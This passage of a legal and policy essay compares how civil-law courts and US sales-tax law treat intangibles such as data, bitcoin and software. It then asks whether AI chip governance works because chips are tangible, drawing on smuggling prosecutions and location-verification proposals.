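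Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, doubts that the last reason fits. The voltage in a wire is available to every subscriber connected to it, and a subscriber who switches on a lamp does not acquire any particular electrons. In Dommering's view, the dentist stole ticks of the meter. This is a fair point about how to describe the offense. But the power company had still supplied energy that it could not supply again, whereas copying a weights file does not use up the file.

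### Diskettes and a virtual amulet

Most of the Dutch court's reasons for calling electricity a good also apply to model weights, which are valuable, expensive to produce, and easy to transfer and store. The one reason that does not apply is that electricity passes out of one person's power into another's, and in 1996 the court treated that reason as decisive.

An employee had taken home diskettes containing important company data and copied them. Prosecutors charged embezzlement, which also requires a "good". As Dommering reports, the court held that an essential feature of a good is that whoever controls it necessarily loses control when someone else obtains it. Computer data lack this feature, so the employee had not embezzled them. The year before, the court had ruled the same way on a bank card's PIN, which a victim still knows after telling it to a robber.

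Of these cases, the 1996 ruling is the closest to a theft of model weights. The court decided that the data were not goods because the company still had them, not because they lacked physical form. It had already accepted electricity and, in 1982, money in a bank account as goods. The Dutch test is therefore close to the English Law Commission's criterion of rivalrousness, though it arose in criminal law.

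In 1987, a Dutch government committee concluded that data are products of the mind and "multiple", meaning non-rivalrous. According to ten Voorde, it therefore proposed separate offenses involving data, and the resulting act came into force in 1993. Dutch law now punishes, for example, breaking into a computer and copying what is on it.

In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court considered whether two virtual items from the online game RuneScape, an amulet and a mask, could be stolen. In 2007 two players had beaten a thirteen-year-old boy and threatened him with knives until he logged in to his account, then moved the items to the account of one of the attackers. AP's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012) reports that this attacker's lawyer argued that the items were neither tangible nor material, and contrasted them with electricity. The court upheld the theft conviction.

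The judges thought that the items could be goods even though they were virtual. The items had real value for the boys, who acquired such things through time and effort. The victim had actual and exclusive control of them within the game, and he lost it through the attackers' actions. The defense also argued that the items were merely data, but the court answered that an object can have features of both data and goods, and that borderline cases depend heavily on the circumstances.

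Lodder's *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013) objects that the items belonged to the game's producer, which lost nothing. Dommering adds that the producer can create more of them whenever prices in the game rise too high. The victim still lost the items, just as someone riding a rented bicycle loses it when it is stolen, even if the rental company has plenty of others. The game's software kept the amulet in only one account at a time, but no software does this for an AI model's weights.

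French courts have gone further than the Dutch. Olivier Laurelli, a blogger, used a search engine to find documents belonging to ANSES, the national food and health safety agency, and downloaded about eight gigabytes of them. Although the agency still had every file, the Cour de cassation upheld his conviction in 2015 for theft of data and for remaining in a computer system after realizing that it was protected. Its brief reasoning did not explain why copying files counts as theft when the owner still has them. Under this ruling, a French prosecutor could charge a person who copied an AI model's weights with theft.

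Under German law, even taking the device may not count as theft if the taker only wants access to its data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a person who took a mobile phone only to check or delete its data. According to heise online's *Mobile phone theft for the purpose of viewing data is not theft*, the court found that the person lacked the intent required for a violent form of theft because they did not mean to keep the phone beyond that. A contractor who borrowed a drive overnight to copy a laboratory's weights might raise the same defense to a charge of stealing the drive. If it succeeded, the contractor would face only charges concerning data or trade secrets.

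### Bitcoin in Tokyo and in Germany

The Dutch decisions concern punishment, but in Japan the definition of a thing determined how much a customer could recover from a bankrupt company. Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange based in Tokyo, shut out its users on 25 February 2014 and went into bankruptcy two months later. One customer's account showed about 459 bitcoin, which the customer calculated was worth some 31 million yen that June.

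Japanese bankruptcy law lets owners take back things that do not belong to the bankrupt company. If the customer owned the bitcoin, the trustee would have to hand it over. Otherwise the customer would be one creditor among many and would probably recover only part of the value. The customer also claimed 7,665,580 yen in damages, mostly for the fall in bitcoin's price while the customer could not access it.

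Tokyo District Court (2015) dismissed both claims. It began with article 85 of the Civil Code and defined a tangible thing as one that occupies space, such as a liquid or a gas. This definition excludes rights, as well as natural forces such as electricity, heat and light. The customer argued that anything a person can exclusively control should count as tangible. The court replied that this test would also make intellectual property rights objects of ownership and blur the code's distinction between rights in things and claims against people.

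The court went on to say that a thing can be owned only if it is corporeal and open to exclusive control. It held that bitcoin met neither requirement. A holder does not have exclusive control because other participants in the network have to verify and record each transfer. There is also no electronic record that is itself the bitcoin, only a history of transactions from which software calculates a balance.

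The court's second reason, that a holder lacks exclusive control of the coins because transferring them requires other people's help, is less convincing. Nobody else could have spent the coins without the private key. The court did not need this reason, since the coins' lack of physical form was enough to defeat the claim. Gullifer, Hara and Mooney (2019), in *English translation of the Mt Gox judgment*, call the decision highly significant but caution that it comes from a lower court and is open to criticism.

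Weights would also fail the first test. The developer of a closed model might do better than a bitcoin holder on the second, at least on the Tokyo court's reasoning, because it can run, move or delete its file without help from other people on a network. Its control stops being exclusive, however, once someone else makes a copy.

A narrow legal definition of a "thing" can leave digital assets unprotected, as a recent German criminal case shows. CoinGeek's *Legal loophole leaves Germany unable to prosecute crypto theft* describes a man who helped someone set up digital wallets, gained access to the 24-word recovery phrase and moved about 25 million tokens, worth €2.5 million, to his own wallets. A higher regional court held that this was not theft, because tokens are not movable things.

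The prosecution also failed on offenses that do not require a thing. According to heise online's *Higher Regional Court*, the judges held that spying on data requires the offender to overcome special protection, such as encryption, and that obtaining a carelessly kept phrase is not enough. The man who emptied the wallets was therefore not guilty of it, although his victim lost everything in them. The judges accepted that a transfer technically alters data but found no offense there either. The data offenses depend on how the offender got in, so someone who broke through encryption to copy weights could be guilty of spying on data even though the laboratory still had them. A developer in Germany would therefore depend heavily on having secured its weights well.

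### Proposals for ownership of data

German scholars have tried to fill the gap in civil law. Harada's Japanese survey of their debate, *ドイツの「データ所有権」論争に関する序論的考察（2）*, traces the debate to 2012, when the carmaker Daimler asked the law professor Thomas Hoeren who owned the data in a car's recorder. Hoeren's answer, published the following year, borrowed from the criminal offense of altering data and assigned data to the person who writes them. Another scholar, Herbert Zech, argued on economic grounds for a transferable exclusive right in data.

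Hoeren's rule would make the developer the owner of the weights, because the developer's training run writes them. But a thief who saves a copy to a new drive also performs an act of writing. To deny the thief ownership of that copy, the rule would have to apply to the information rather than to each recording of it, which would make it much like a new intellectual property right. Zech's proposal would openly create an exclusive right, so it would have to define which copying infringes that right.

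The European Union has so far favored rights of access to data over ownership of it. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars a right to access the data those products generate, but does not make anyone the owner of that data.

### Where chips and weights end up

To compare the five systems, suppose that the dealer who bought the laboratory's stolen server regularly sells such equipment and has resold the server to a business that knew nothing of the theft.

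| | Is a weights file a "thing" or property? | What happens to the business that bought the server? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Not a thing | Must return it |
| Netherlands | Neither a thing nor a "good" in civil law | Must return it if the laboratory claims it within three years of the theft |
| Japan | Not a thing | Must return it if the laboratory claims it within two years and repays the price |
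| France | Possibly incorporeal property | Must return it if the laboratory claims it within three years and repays the price |
| Austria | Possibly an incorporeal thing | Becomes the owner |

The five systems differ over which innocent party should bear the loss, and an owner is worse off in Austria than in England. For chips, civil law therefore offers compute governance a clearer definition but no stronger right to recover them. The difference hardly matters to officials who stop a shipment, because they act under customs or export law rather than as owners.

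The civil codes mostly give a developer weaker grounds for claiming model weights as property than English law now does. The UK's 2025 Act leaves judges free to recognize new kinds of property, whereas a German judge has to apply section 90 until the legislature changes it. Only the French theft ruling clearly covers copying. In a tax case, Louisiana treated software as corporeal, which shows that judges in a civil-law system can also broaden the category of physical things.

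Legislatures have made rules for intangibles despite the definitions. In the *Memorie van toelichting*, an explanatory memorandum to a second computer-crime bill, the Dutch government put the word for "seizure" of data in quotation marks and dealt separately with making data inaccessible or destroying them. A 2021 German statute uses a legal fiction for electronic securities, which exist only as entries in a register. It deems them to be things under section 90, so that their holders have the protection of owners. The fiction works because the register shows who holds each security. A statute could also deem weights to be things, but no register could show that a developer held the only copy.

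## Why has software been taxed by how it was delivered?

Most US states tax retail sales of tangible personal property. Tennessee, California and New Orleans defined the term in nearly the same words, as personal property that people can see, weigh, measure, feel, touch or otherwise perceive with their senses. A program on a reel of tape seemed to meet this definition, but the same program sent over a telephone line did not. Courts disagreed for decades about whether the delivery method should affect the tax, and legislatures mostly settled the question by changing the definition.

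### A tax designed for shops

Many states introduced sales taxes during the Depression of the 1930s. Shops then sold mostly goods, and the taxes left out most services. The seller usually adds the tax to the price and passes it on to the state. A companion "use tax" covers goods that residents buy elsewhere and bring home.

Some transactions combine goods with something else, and officials need a way to classify them. California has had a rule for this since 1933, which appears in the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Sales And Use Tax Regulations* (2026). Officials look for the "true object" of the contract. No tax is due when an author sends a publisher a manuscript, because the author is not selling paper. A shop that sells copies of the finished book is selling goods, so it owes tax on the full price, even though the paper costs very little. A software buyer could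 be compared to either the publisher or someone buying the book.

### Three courts and a reel of tape

Commerce Union Bank in Tennessee bought programs for tasks such as payroll, at prices from $700 to almost $60,000. Some came on punch cards, which the bank destroyed after loading them. Others came on magnetic tape, which cost about $11 a reel and which the bank returned to the vendor. The state compared the programs to phonograph records. The Tennessee Supreme Court, which heard the bank's case, had upheld a tax on film rentals in 1948. It observed then that a record by the tenor Enrico Caruso sells for far more than the material in it, and that taxing only the material would be unworkable.

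Writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *Commerce Union Bank v. Tidwell*, Fones (1976) rejected the comparison between program tapes and music recordings. A music lover, he wrote, had no practical way to bring Caruso's voice home except on a record, but a vendor could type a program into the bank's computer or send it by telephone. He concluded that the tape was incidental and that the bank had bought intangible information. He considered a program sent by telephone intangible "without question", and thought the same principle applied to tape. On this view, software was untaxed however it was delivered.

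Maryland's highest court disagreed in 1983. Equitable Trust, another bank, had paid about $35,000 for three ready-made programs on tape, and most of the reported cases supported its claim that the programs were intangible. Rodowsky (1983), in *Comptroller of the Treasury v. Equitable Trust Co*, thought those cases misunderstood the technology, writing that "a meaningful sequence of magnetic impulses cannot float in space." A computer loading a tape reads the magnetic pattern and creates a matching one in its own memory, so the program never leaves the tape.

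He also worried that if a court separated information from its medium whenever the buyer mainly wanted the information, books, films and records would escape the tax too. He thought it didn't matter that a buyer might use a tape only once, since a dress pattern used for one dress is still taxable.

Rodowsky conceded that the bank's argument would have had merit if the vendor had sent the programs electronically, with no tangible carrier. But the bank had bought tapes, and could not avoid tax on them by describing an untaxed purchase it might have made. This is a good answer to Fones, who had relied on delivery methods that the vendors in his case had not used. Rodowsky's concession also gave software companies a reason to send programs electronically instead of on tape.

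In the third case, vendors sent South Central Bell tapes of software for the switching equipment in its New Orleans telephone exchanges, and an affiliated company sent it billing and accounting software over a telephone line. The city charged $434,603 in tax on both. Louisiana's supreme court had already equated "tangible personal property" in the city's tax law with corporeal movables, a category in the state's civil code.

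Hall (1994), in *South Cent. Bell Telephone v. Barthelemy*, held that all of the software was corporeal. He reasoned that recorded software takes up space on a disk and makes physical things happen, and that a device that reads the disk helps people perceive it, as other instruments do for things the senses can't detect alone. Bell could not use either program until its own machines had recorded it. After that, the software was in the city in physical form, however it had arrived. Like the Tennessee court, the Louisiana court made delivery irrelevant, but it did so by making all of the software taxable.

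Hall distinguished the copy on Bell's machines from the copyright in the program, which is incorporeal and which the vendors had kept. In *Your Response v Datateam*, by contrast, the English Court of Appeal refused to treat recorded information as something anyone could possess. If a court applied Hall's reasoning to model weights, each recorded copy would be a corporeal thing, including one that someone had made on their own drive. Hall's ruling allows a city to tax a copy but gives a developer no claim to copies on other people's drives.

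Justice Watson dissented on the software that had come by telephone. He pointed out that people were already downloading programs from online bulletin boards without paying tax, and he did not think the ordinary meaning of "tangible" could cover data sent by modem. In a footnote, Hall declined to decide whether the tax would apply if someone in New Orleans used software over a telephone line and never recorded it there. Most people use closed AI models this way today, and Hall's argument relies on a physical copy, so it does little to help a city tax software that is not copied there.

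### Ready-made and custom software

Many states tax ready-made software ("prewritten" or "canned") but not software written for one customer. The theory is that a customer who orders custom software is buying the programmer's work, which is a service. The Maryland General Assembly's *Retail Sales Tax* (1984) exempted custom software one year after the *Equitable Trust* ruling.

The Louisiana court refused to distinguish custom programs from ready-made ones. A disk stores both in the same way, so the distinction has nothing to do with tangibility. It is also hard to apply, because businesses adapt much of the standard software they buy, and a vendor could make small changes to avoid the tax. To comply with the ruling, the Louisiana Department of Revenue and Taxation (1995) began treating all software sales as sales of tangible property. The distinction later returned in a rule from the Louisiana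 Department of Revenue, which lists "canned" software as an example of tangible property, together with electronic files, video downloads and electricity.

California's Regulation 1502, the state's main rule on software, shows how much can depend on the distinction. Suppose a vendor adapts an existing AI model for one customer, delivers it on a drive and charges $10 million without itemizing the work. The result counts as custom software if the existing model sells for no more than half of that price. At $5 million, no tax is due. At $6 million, the tax applies to the whole $10 million, which at a rate of 8 percent comes to $800,000. (California has a special rule for copyrighted software that can reduce this sum.)

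### Changing the definition

Tennessee's legislature responded to Fones's ruling by defining software as tangible personal property. According to the Tennessee Supreme Court (1986), lawmakers then realized that this definition could also make a company pay tax on programs it wrote for its own use, so they changed it.

About two dozen states have since joined the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, adopted in 2002 to make their rules more uniform. It defines tangible personal property as things that people can see, weigh or touch, plus electricity, water, gas, steam and prewritten software. Prewritten software qualifies however it is delivered, although a member state may exempt downloads. Tennessee, an associate member, has similar wording in its code and quotes it in tax guidance.

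These definitions apply only to the taxes for which legislatures wrote them. LBMC's *Tennessee SaaS Tax Ruling Creates Refund Opportunity* describes a dispute over Tennessee's business tax, which is separate from its sales tax. The software company SAP argued that its license fees came from intangible property. The court applied Fones's 1976 ruling and agreed, both for software that customers installed and for software they used over the internet. The same license can therefore count as tangible property for Tennessee's sales tax and intangible property for its business tax.

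This history counts against the power claim, the idea that a state's legal power over AI depends on a tangible object. Calling software tangible did little more than bring it under a tax Tennessee already had, so it is weak evidence that a state needs a tangible object before it can tax. In 2021 Maryland's legislature was able to tax "digital products" by adding them as a separate category instead.

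### California's rules before 2027

Until the end of 2026, the method of delivery affects how software is taxed more in California than in many other states. Under Regulation 1502, tax applies to the whole license fee when a vendor hands over ready-made software on a disk or drive. No tax is due if the customer downloads the software, or if the vendor installs it on the customer's computer from a disk and takes the disk away, a practice known as "load and leave".

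The regulation also covers rented computers. A customer whose staff operate a computer in the building that houses it has leased tangible property, but there is no lease if they operate it over a network. AI companies that rent chips almost always use them over a network.

The rule for disks and drives has become uncertain. A 1993 California statute excludes the value of intellectual property from the taxable price when an agreement licenses a copyright or patent together with a physical item. In cases brought by Nortel and Lucent, courts applied this statute to ready-made software delivered on tapes and discs. CDTFA's *Software Technology Transfer Agreements Discussion Paper* (2025) summarizes the 2015 *Lucent* ruling, which held that putting software on a disc does not make the software tangible. Only the disc was taxable, at roughly the price of a blank one. California's courts came close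 to the position that Tennessee's legislature overturned decades earlier.

### A $10 million model, delivered three ways

Suppose an AI developer licenses a model to a company for $10 million, the combined state and local tax rate is 8 percent, and the buyer has no special exemption. The model is ready-made, because the developer offers it to other customers too. The license also includes the software that runs the model. This could matter because California's new law defines software as coded instructions, and a buyer who received only the weights could argue that they are numbers, not instructions, and therefore data.

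Indiana taxes downloads of ready-made software, but since 2018 it has excluded software that customers only use over the internet. Tennessee has taxed this remote use since 2015.

| | On a drive | By download | By remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, to the end of 2026 | $800,000, or about $8 if only a $100 drive is taxable | $0 | $0 |
| Indiana | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| Tennessee | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
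| California, from January 2027 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

A California buyer in 2026 could therefore save up to $800,000 by downloading the file instead of receiving it on a drive. The weights, the price and the computers that run the model would be the same. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's lawmakers, complained that the state was "taxing similar transactions differently depending on the delivery method".

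### The new laws of 2025 and 2026

On June 29, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill to change this. From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 122* (2026) will treat ready-made software as tangible personal property, whether the customer receives it on a drive, downloads it or uses it on someone else's server. The state's administration had estimated that such a change would raise $450 million for the general fund and $560 million for local governments in the 2026–27 budget year. More than 20 states already tax remotely accessed software in some form, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BDO's *California Moves to Subject Digital Prewritten Software to Sales and Use Tax* explains that the law also ends the *Lucent* treatment, because it makes copyright interests in the software tangible property too.

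Lawmakers wrote the new definition to fit what they wanted to tax, so its exclusions have little to do with physical form. It excludes digital books, music, films, video games and crypto-tokens. By Hall's reasoning, a novel stored on a laptop is just as corporeal as an accounting program stored beside it, but California will treat only the program as tangible.

Customers who pay to use a developer's model will generally owe tax even if they never receive the weights. The law exempts some online services that depend mainly on human effort, but not the right to use a provider's software through a web browser or a program interface, which is how most businesses reach AI models. Cloud services on which customers run their own software count as "digital infrastructure" and stay untaxed. A company could therefore owe tax for using a developer's model on the developer's servers, but not for renting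 a cloud company's chips to run its own copy of an open-weight model. BDO notes that services between these two, which combine rented computers with ready-made software tools, remain a gray area. (Export law deals with rented chips separately.)

The delivery method will still affect who pays the tax. A customer who buys more than $5 million of downloaded or remotely accessed software from one seller in a year generally has to calculate the tax and send it to the state. In the $10 million example, the seller would owe the tax if the software came on a drive, but the buyer would have to pay the state directly if it were downloaded. CDTFA's *Application of Sales and Use Tax to Digital Products* (2026) describes plans for emergency rules on this threshold and on software that a company uses in several places. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California SB 122 CDTFA Workshop Addresses Software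 and SaaS Tax Rules*, the department acknowledged at a workshop on the new law that many issues were still open and that some of the relief businesses wanted would need new legislation.

Other states had widened their taxes the year before. Louisiana extended its sales tax to a wide range of digital products and remotely accessed software in January 2025. Washington began taxing custom software, which most states had treated as a service, in October 2025. Maryland began taxing many data and information technology services at 3 percent in July 2025. It had taxed downloads of ready-made software since 2021, 38 years after Rodowsky suggested that they might escape tax. Maryland's tax officials read the 2021 law as also covering remote access. Aprio's *Dissecting Maryland's Taxation of Digital Products* questions that reading because the law refers to products that a customer obtains or a seller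 delivers, and a customer who uses software on the seller's server arguably receives nothing.

### Untaxed chips and customs duties

AI chips have never raised this difficulty, because they are tangible under every version of the definition. An 8 percent tax on a $300,000 server would be $24,000. But many states, including Virginia and Texas, have exempted servers and other equipment for large data centers, usually if the operator invests a minimum amount and creates a certain number of jobs. In a state with such an exemption and a rule like Tennessee's, a customer could owe tax for using a model remotely while the data center's owner paid none on the chips that run it.

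Customs law has a similar history. Countries have traditionally charged import duties on goods, and software used to cross borders on tapes and disks. Since 1984, international customs rules have allowed a country to value such a tape as if it were blank. Under this approach, a customs officer would value a $10 million model on a $100 drive at $100, much as under *Lucent*. Some American import powers also apply only to material articles.

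For files sent over a network, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 not to impose customs duties on "electronic transmissions", and they renewed this moratorium repeatedly. They have never agreed on what it covers. Indonesia has argued that it protects the transmission but not the content, and in 2018 added software and other digital goods to its tariff schedule at a rate of zero. India and South Africa objected that the moratorium was costing developing countries revenue. In 2024 ministers extended it until their next conference, held in March 2026, or until March 31, 2026, whichever came first. Without a new agreement, it would then expire.

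Countries would not have needed the moratorium if they had no legal power to charge duties on intangible imports. Those duties would, however, be harder to collect than duties on physical goods. A customs officer can hold a drive at the border until the importer pays, but a download does not pass through a customs post. The government would have to find the importer or the foreign seller through other records, such as payments.

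### Sales and secret copies

California's new law relies on such records. It places the sale of software on a drive where the drive is, and the sale of a download usually at the buyer's address in the seller's records, starting with the billing address. It treats remote use as happening where the user is, wherever the server is. Tax officials can audit the seller's accounts or, for very large purchases, the buyer's, so they do not need to find the software.

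But the tax applies only if someone pays. Someone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro for free owes no sales tax, though the same file would be taxable if a developer charged for it and supplied the software to run it. A contractor who secretly copies a laboratory's weights owes neither sales tax nor use tax, because the contractor has bought nothing from a retailer. The copying also leaves no invoice or billing address. If the contractor then sells the file, that sale may be taxable, but the contractor is unlikely to report it, and classifying the file as tangible would not help officials find it.

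## Does governing AI through chips work because chips are tangible?

Officials searching for 20,000 AI chips can look for a large building with a power supply to match, but they have almost no clues to help them find a secret copy of a weights file. The control claim, the idea that rules on chips work because chips are tangible, is based on this difference. Its founding statement is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which argues that four properties make AI hardware governable and credits Tim Hwang with an early account of hardware's importance in 2018. Tangibility explains part of why chips are easier to govern, but much of the advantage depends on how few companies can make them.

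### The four properties

The argument begins with how much hardware advanced AI needs. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months since 2010. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers kept up the pace by buying more of them.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their scale. A system with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building may cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and a power connection.

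Compute is excludable because the holder of a chip can unplug it. Even hackers who break in lose their access once the operator notices them. The paper contrasts this with published research, which people can keep sharing after the original website removes it. Similarly, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print very fine circuit patterns. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs.

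The paper rates compute against data, talent and the trained model that comes out at the end, among other things:

| | Compute | Data | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

Tangibility does not explain these ratings. Trained models are intangible, yet they score as high as compute on supply concentration because only a few organizations can train the most advanced ones. Talent, meaning skilled people, is as physical as chips but scores low on quantifiability because nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's ability.

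### Which properties need a physical object?

Being tangible is not enough to make a thing governable in the way that compute governance requires. A screwdriver is tangible, so its owner can lock it in a drawer and a court can order a thief to return it. But no government could keep screwdrivers from a rival country, because countless workshops can make them and nobody notices when someone uses one.

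How easily chips can be detected depends on physical facts, mostly how many chips are in one place. Twenty thousand chips in one building are conspicuous because of the power they draw and the heat they give off, whereas a single server fits in a crate and looks much like any other computer. Sastry and colleagues accept that someone could hide a data center underground or inside a factory, and that developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Distributed training would make compute harder to detect, even though every chip would still be tangible. Even after officials find a data center, they need the operator's records to learn which models run there, because they cannot tell from outside.

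Some intangible things are easy to detect. A bank can see every transfer between its customers' accounts because each one passes through the bank's system. Tax officials use similar transaction records to find sales of downloaded software.

Both tangible and intangible goods can be excludable. A locked door keeps people away from a chip, encryption keeps people who have not paid from watching a film service, and the developer of a closed AI model can shut out a customer by cancelling their account. Most people who use AI chips rent them over a network, so their access also depends on passwords and network settings. Possession of the chip matters because it gives the operator control over those settings.

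The owner of a screwdriver can exclude other people from that screwdriver but not from screwdrivers in general. Export controls try to exclude a country from a whole class of chips. Possessing individual chips does not achieve this, because the government also needs to make sure that no one else supplies the country with chips of that class.

A weights file is easier to measure exactly than most physical objects, because a computer can report its size to the byte, but officials cannot find out how many copies exist. Chips are easier to count, since their makers know how many left the factory. However, a count of chips is useful only if their capacity is measured well. The US rules of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then designed the A800 for China, with the same processing speed as its restricted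 A100 but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. Although the A800 was tangible and countable, the rules did not cover it until the US revised the thresholds a year later.

Of the four properties, supply concentration depends least on chips being tangible. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML's lead rests on knowledge as well as machinery. If ten more companies learned to make chips as good as Nvidia's, the chips would still be physical objects, but American export licenses would matter much less. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change. They also describe concentration as a key factor that strengthens the other three properties, so a less concentrated supply chain would weaken those too. For example, a regulator can ask three suppliers for their customer lists, but could not realistically do the same with three hundred suppliers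 in forty countries.

Concentration among makers is not enough either. Nvidia also dominates the market for gaming graphics cards, which do similar arithmetic, but their owners include millions of households. Tracking all those cards would be expensive and intrusive, and the paper recommends excluding small-scale hardware from compute governance. Data center chips are easier to govern partly because relatively few organizations buy them in large numbers.

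Tangibility does prevent chips from being copied like files, which market concentration cannot do. If the first buyer of an H200, one of Nvidia's data center chips, could duplicate it as easily as a file, TSMC's market share would no longer matter. Smugglers who want a thousand chips have to obtain and move all of them, whereas a thief who has copied a model's weights once can make any further copies from that one. Chips are rivalrous because they are physical, although intangible things such as crypto-tokens can be rivalrous too.

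The control claim is therefore partly right. Chips are governable because they are hard to copy, hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. A screwdriver is also tangible, but it shares only the first of these features.

### Front companies and false papers

Smuggling cases show how well the controls work after a chip has left its maker. In cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors charged eleven people over about $974 million in restricted chips and servers (Faisal, 2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*). Two have pleaded guilty, and the charges against the other nine are still unproven.

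The cases involve much the same method. A front company with a respectable name buys the hardware from an American supplier. In the earliest case, the front company was Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida. The paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. The shipments included A100, H200 and newer B200 chips.

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the latest of these cases on October 1. A grand jury indicted the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles, on three counts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts a fifth prosecution and describes relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. It also reports that the Commerce Department will require licenses to ship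 advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $974 million would buy about 3,200 servers, or 26,000 chips. If they used as much power as H100s, they would draw about 33 megawatts. Together they would make up a single cluster slightly larger than the one in the example above. The real number of chips could be quite different, since prices vary and smugglers charge more.

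The cases also include only what investigators discovered. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The best available count of smuggled chips is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, even though chips may be countable in principle.

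Nvidia was slow to accept that its chips were being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers that contain Nvidia's chips. He had never acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators of both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

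Chips can also reach a restricted user through a series of ordinary-looking sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

The chips in all these cases remained physical objects that an officer could have picked up, but the authorities didn't know where they were or who had them. A seller controls a server only until delivery, and after that the government depends on invoices and shipping documents, which people can forge. The chip's physical nature helps again once someone has found it, because officials can then seize it. But finding it costs money, and the agency that enforces the rules has only a fraction of the sums involved in the trade, as Dennis (2026) points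 out in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

### Chips that report where they are

One proposed remedy is to have the chips supply the missing information. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometers away. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centers, is more than 1,900 kilometers from mainland China. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor answers a server in neighboring Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot travel faster than light.

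Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it would not distinguish two data centers in the same city. That is often accurate enough for export controls, which usually depend on which country the chip is in. The more serious limitation is that a chip's location does not show who is using it, which matters when its owner rents it out over a network.

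The method also relies on knowing which chip is replying. A chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret key. The key is information, so people can copy it, as they can copy weights. If someone extracted it, a different machine in Malaysia could reply while the chip itself was in China. A well-designed chip makes the key very hard to extract, but verifying the location of a tangible chip still depends on keeping intangible information secret.

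Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the change particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or given a total to compare that number with. Voltgrid News adds that the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip, so they would not help find the A100s and H200s in the smuggling cases.

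The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require something similar. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose timed signals, but it could also choose periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a company can prepare for periodic audits if it knows when the inspectors are coming. A weak mechanism could satisfy the bill while giving officials little information.

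Chipmakers have said different things in public and in private about whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia was already offering its own tracking tool, which fits Foster's account.

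Some policymakers have suggested going further and building in a "kill switch" to disable smuggled chips remotely. This would restore the power to exclude after the seller has lost possession. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying that such a switch would give hackers a way in. This is a serious objection, because a stolen code that disables thousands of chips at once could do more damage than a few stolen chips. It applies much less to a mechanism that only reports a chip's location.

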